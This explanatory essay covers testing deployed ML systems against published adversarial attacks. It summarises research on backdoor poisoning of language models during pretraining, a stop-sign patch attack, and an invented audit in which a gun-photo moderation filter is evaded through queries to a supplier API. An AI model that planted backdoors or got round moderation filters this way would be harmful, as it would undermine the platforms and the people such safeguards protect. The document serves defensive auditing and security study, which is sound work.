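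Earlier work on poisoning during pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training, assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the data. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in all of them. If each document had 1,000 tokens, the poison would make up about 0.004% of the smallest training set and 0.0001% of the largest.

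A plausible explanation is that the backdoor's trigger hardly ever appears in ordinary text, so adding more ordinary text does little to teach the model a different response to it. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data.

The largest training set in these experiments was about 43 times the size of the smallest. A commercial model trained on, say, 15 trillion tokens would use about 58 times as much data as the largest, so applying the result to such a model means extrapolating over a wider range than the experiments covered. The researchers also put the poisoned documents directly into the training data. An outsider would need the developer to collect the documents and not filter them out, and the backdoor would have to survive any later training.

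Poisoning also lacks the main advantage of other attacks through text, which is that the attacker can adjust the wording after each attempt. Someone poisoning a model has to publish the documents and wait for a developer to collect them, train a model and release it, which may take many months, before finding out whether the trigger works.

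## Designing a test of a deployed system

To find out whether a published attack threatens a particular product, someone has to run it against that product. A careless test can miss a real weakness or report one that doesn't exist. A failed attack on the product means little until the tester knows that the attack works on its original target, so that check comes first.

### Permission and legal risk

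Attacking someone else's product can break anti-hacking law or the provider's terms of service, even if the auditor means well. In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, CyberScoop reports. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing an auditor or closing their account, and it may not cover someone who makes a model misbehave without breaking into anything. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, complained that AI companies implicitly threaten to ban outside researchers who demonstrate safety flaws.

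A safe harbour is a company's promise not to take legal action against research that meets certain conditions. HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that reward people for reporting flaws, published a standard version for AI in January. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and support the researcher if a third party brings a claim. Under the published conditions, the company cannot withdraw the protection afterwards and should not decide alone whether the research was in good faith.

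The safe harbour covers only systems that the company owns or controls. Someone who tests a website's photo filter may therefore be protected by the website but not by the supplier whose model the filter uses. It also doesn't add to the systems that researchers may test. HackerOne switches on its older safe harbour, for conventional security research, in every new programme, but companies have to opt in to the AI version.

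Each provider sets its own terms. IBM (2025) protects research that avoids harm to individuals, the public and IBM, and that meets some further requirements. OpenAI invites people to report vulnerabilities and refers them to the rules of its reward programme. Such an invitation does not permit every method, but an auditor may learn this only when the provider closes the account halfway through the test. The auditor is then left with a low success rate that has nothing to do with the model.

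A written agreement with the company makes the test safer. It should specify the systems, accounts, dates and number of queries, and list a person to call if something breaks. It should also specify whether the auditor may publish, since a company that can veto publication will probably allow only flattering results.

### Deciding what counts as failure

Next, the tester should write the threat model, before running anything. Eykholt and colleagues suggest asking what an attacker would need before starting the attack, whether having those things would reveal a larger security problem, and whether ordinary security measures already deal with that problem. If the attack requires an administrator's password, the company can skip the test and spend the money on protecting passwords. A threat model written after the test can often be recognized because the attacker's assumed query limit matches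 the number of queries the attack happened to use.

The tester then defines failure as an event that harms somebody, such as a scanner delivering a malicious email. Averages over video frames are a poor substitute because they don't show how the failures are distributed. Suppose two patches each hide a stop sign in 60% of frames. The first hides it in every frame on six approaches out of ten and in no frame on the other four. The second hides it in six frames out of ten on every approach. If the car remembers any sign it has detected, the first patch succeeds on 60% of approaches and the second never does. A study that reports thousands of frames from a handful of drives therefore probably hasn't measured how often the attack would cause harm.

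### Measuring the product and the attack separately

Products make mistakes even when nobody is attacking them, so the tester has to measure the error rate on unaltered inputs. A control, such as a random pattern the same size as the adversarial patch, is also useful. Otherwise, if a detector already misses half of all distant signs, those misses will look like the effect of the sticker.

Before trying the attack on the product, the tester should reproduce it on the model in the original paper. This can take a lot of work, as Hamon and Junklewitz show in *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks*. They rebuilt GRAPHITE, a method for computing patches that make a classifier misread traffic signs. They used the same model and data as the original team, but the GRAPHITE paper left out several settings, and they had to repair the published code. They measured how often a patch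 worked across simulated changes of view and lighting.

| Version of the attack | Average success |
|---|---|
| Original code | 77.53% |
| Rebuilt, same simulated changes | 75.37% |
| Rebuilt, no simulated changes | 68.44% |
| Rebuilt, different simulated changes | 54.97% |

The second row is a good reproduction. The last row suggests that the attack was partly tuned to the changes its designers had chosen. In another simulation, the success rate fell from 70% to 23% when the researchers changed only the perspective, and to 7% when they also rotated the patch, shifted its hue, and made the picture brighter and more saturated. When they printed patches and stuck them on a real stop sign in a laboratory, a small change in camera angle could make the attack succeed or fail.

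Running the unrepaired code on a car would have produced a low success rate, which a tester might have attributed to the car's resistance to the attack. The tester should therefore decide in advance how close the reproduction must come to the published figure, and explain any shortfall before testing the deployed system. The researchers who tested four production cars did this with advice from the original teams.

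Hamon and Junklewitz conclude that these difficulties should lower estimates of the threat, since an attacker would face them too. This is only partly convincing, because an attacker needs to get the code working just once and can then share it, and AI coding tools have made this kind of repair much easier since 2023.

### Adding knowledge one piece at a time

The first attempt on the product should use only what the imagined attacker would have. If it fails, the attack may not have transferred to the product's model, resizing may have destroyed it, or a rate limit may have cut it off, among other possible reasons. To find out which, the tester repeats the attack with one more piece of information or with one safeguard switched off. If success jumps from 5% to 60% once the tester knows how the product resizes pictures, the secrecy of the resizing method was providing most of the protection,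 and an attacker can often discover that method with little effort.

When either of two safeguards would stop the attack alone, switching off only one won't let it through, so the tester also has to try with both off. The last attempt uses the model's parameters. Vassilev and colleagues explain that such white-box tests are mainly meant to examine the worst case, so the result doesn't predict what an outsider would achieve.

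The main barrier to an attack may have nothing to do with machine learning. *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021) reported from tests at Microsoft that access control and permissions remained the most significant protection for systems that rely on machine learning. A company can reasonably depend on these controls, but it should know that it is doing so, or it may remove them in the next redesign.

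For every attempt, including the failures, the tester should record the number of queries, the money spent, the hours worked and whether anyone noticed the attempt. Staff who know about a test will watch more closely than usual, so during part of the test, only their managers should know it is happening.

The tester then reports the results to everyone who can fix the problem and agrees on a publication date with them. After the fix, the tester has to try a new version of the attack, designed with knowledge of the fix, because resending the old files shows only whether the company has blocked those files. Vassilev and colleagues similarly advise researchers who propose a defence to try to break it themselves and to measure its effect on accuracy. A filter that blocks every attack but also blocks a tenth of honest customers is a poor fix.

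### How many runs are enough

If an attack succeeds with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no success in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest success rate still compatible with n failures, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Runs, all unsuccessful | True success rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
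| 29 | 9.8% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

An attack that usually works can still fail three times in a row. To bring the upper bound on its success rate below 10%, the tester needs 29 runs without a success, since 28 leave the bound at 10.1%. By the same calculation, three successes in three runs show only that the true rate is probably above 37%.

When some runs succeed, the tester needs a two-sided confidence interval. In the test of production cars, 2 of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and surrogate model worked, which gives a 95% interval of about 1% to 22%. The lower end is the success rate at which two or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which two or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time.

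That calculation treats the 30 combinations as independent, but they shared four cars and three attacks, and both successes came from the same sign on the same car. Counting all 90 drives, with six successes, would narrow the interval to about 2.5% to 14%, but the extra precision is false because repeating a drive never changed the outcome. For estimating the share of car models that are vulnerable, there are only four observations, one of them positive, which gives an interval from under 1% to 81%. Even this assumes that the researchers picked the cars at random. A hundred more drives in the vulnerable car would improve the estimate for that car but add no information about the others.

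The tester should also fix the number of runs in advance. If an attack works 5% of the time, but a tester who stops at the first success gets it on the fourth run, the reported rate would be 25%. According to a table of standards from KIOS, a research centre in Cyprus, a document by the European standards body ETSI says that formal criteria can determine when security testing stops.

### An invented audit

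An online marketplace bans the sale of guns. It sends every new listing photo to a supplier's photo-moderation API, which returns labels with scores, and blocks the listing if the score for "firearm" is above 0.6. After five blocked listings, it closes the seller's account. A new paper describes two attacks on such filters, one that alters the picture using only surrogate models and one that improves the altered picture through repeated queries. The marketplace hires auditors to find out whether either attack would work on its filter.

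Both the marketplace and the supplier give written permission. The auditors may use 20 seller accounts and one ordinary API account, and the marketplace hides their listings from buyers. The auditors may publish their findings 90 days after reporting them.

The imagined attacker is a seller with $500, two weeks, some programming skill and no inside knowledge. The seller can open ten marketplace accounts, and can also buy access to the supplier's API, because the marketplace names the supplier in its privacy policy. The auditors count an attack as successful if the filter accepts the listing and at least two of three people recognise a gun in the photo.

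The auditors begin with 200 unaltered photos of guns, and the filter accepts 12, or 6%. This result is worth reporting because, if photos pass independently, a seller who tries five different ones has a 27% chance of getting at least one through without any attack. The filter also blocks 4 of 200 harmless photos. For the remaining tests, the auditors draw at random from the 188 gun photos that the filter blocked. When they add random noise as strong as the attack's changes to 100 of these, 2 pass.

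Next they reproduce the surrogate attack on the paper's own target, a public model, where the paper reports 90% success. Their first attempt reaches 61%. They find that their software has been compressing the files, correct this, and succeed on 88 of 100. The query attack works on 29 of 30, close to the published 98%. They attack the marketplace only after these checks.

| What the auditors had | Attack | Photos accepted | 95% interval |
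|---|---|---|---|
| Seller accounts | Surrogates | 11 of 100 | 6% to 19% |
| Seller accounts and the resizing method | Surrogates | 34 of 100 | 25% to 44% |
| Seller accounts | Queries | 0 of 30 | 0% to 10% |
| Seller accounts, with account closure switched off | Queries | 18 of 30 | 41% to 77% |
| Seller accounts and an API account that shows scores | Queries | 24 of 30 | 61% to 92% |

The fourth row shows that account closure was stopping the query attack and that the filter itself offers little resistance. If the auditors had stopped after the third row, they would have concluded that the attack fails. The last row shows that an adaptive attacker can avoid account closure by perfecting the picture through the supplier's API and uploading only the finished version to the marketplace. After two days of setup, this took an average of 1,900 queries per successful picture, or $2.85 at the supplier's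 price of $1.50 per 1,000 queries.

The supplier's monitoring flagged none of these queries. They all came from one account in the same week, so this is closer to a single observation than to 30.

After the auditors report the problem, the supplier stops showing scores to new customers. The original attack then fails on all 30 pictures, because its code needs scores. The auditors switch to a method that uses only labels and succeed on 9 of 30, with an average of 14,000 queries, or $21, per successful picture. The filter now blocks 5 of 200 harmless photos instead of 4, a difference that could easily be chance. The auditors give this verdict:

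> The published query attack was a practical threat to this filter. Before the fix, an outsider with an API account got 24 of 30 recognisable gun photos accepted (95% interval 61% to 92%) for about $3 each in queries. After the fix, a different attack still succeeded on 9 of 30 (15% to 49%) for about $21 each, so the fix raises the cost but does not remove the threat. Closing seller accounts does not prevent either attack. We tested still photos of guns on one version of the filter. We did not test other banned goods, video, reports from buyers, staff checks after publication, or attackers who spread their queries over several API accounts.

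### What current guidance covers

No published guidance that an auditor can use today covers this whole procedure. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues is most useful for writing the threat model. It gives each type of attack an identifier, such as NISTAML.025 for black-box evasion, so an auditor can state exactly what a test included. The taxonomy is voluntary guidance and does not recommend an acceptable level of risk, because that depends on the application. It also warns that, without reliable benchmarks, results from different papers routinely cannot be compared.

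MITRE ATLAS, the public catalogue of attacks, helps with the steps around the attack. It divides attacks into phases, and Eykholt and colleagues use this division to point out that evasion comes in the middle, after steps such as reconnaissance that research papers mostly skip. An auditor can ask at which phase the company would notice something. But the catalogue covers techniques and cases, and doesn't show how often an attack would succeed against a particular product.

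The main new standard of 2026 is EN 304 223, a set of baseline security requirements for AI that ETSI (2026) announced in January. According to HackerOne's *Europe’s New AI Security Standard*, developers have to test a system's security before release, operators are expected to test it again before deployment, and ETSI encourages them to use independent testers. HackerOne sells such testing, so it has an interest in reading the requirements broadly. The edition from SIST, the Slovenian standards institute, is only 16 pages, which leaves little room for details such as how many test runs are enough. Wired-Gov reported in January that a companion document on assessing compliance was still in development. Until it is published, a company could run a very weak test and still claim to have tested its system.

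The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are preparing more procedural guidance. *Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) adapts existing software-testing standards to AI. *Testing of AI — Part 7* is meant to cover how to plan and carry out red teaming, in which testers act as attackers, but ISO and IEC list it as a work item and have not published it.

Older standards cover the narrower task of measuring a model. In *Review of EU and international standards*, Mavroyiannos, Gurov and colleagues (2026) went through 886 standards for a European project on AI in safety-critical devices and chose two for detailed study, ISO/IEC 24029-1 and 24029-2, both on the robustness of neural networks. An auditor could use them to examine the marketplace's filter as a model, but would still have to find out separately that anyone can rehearse an attack through the supplier's API.
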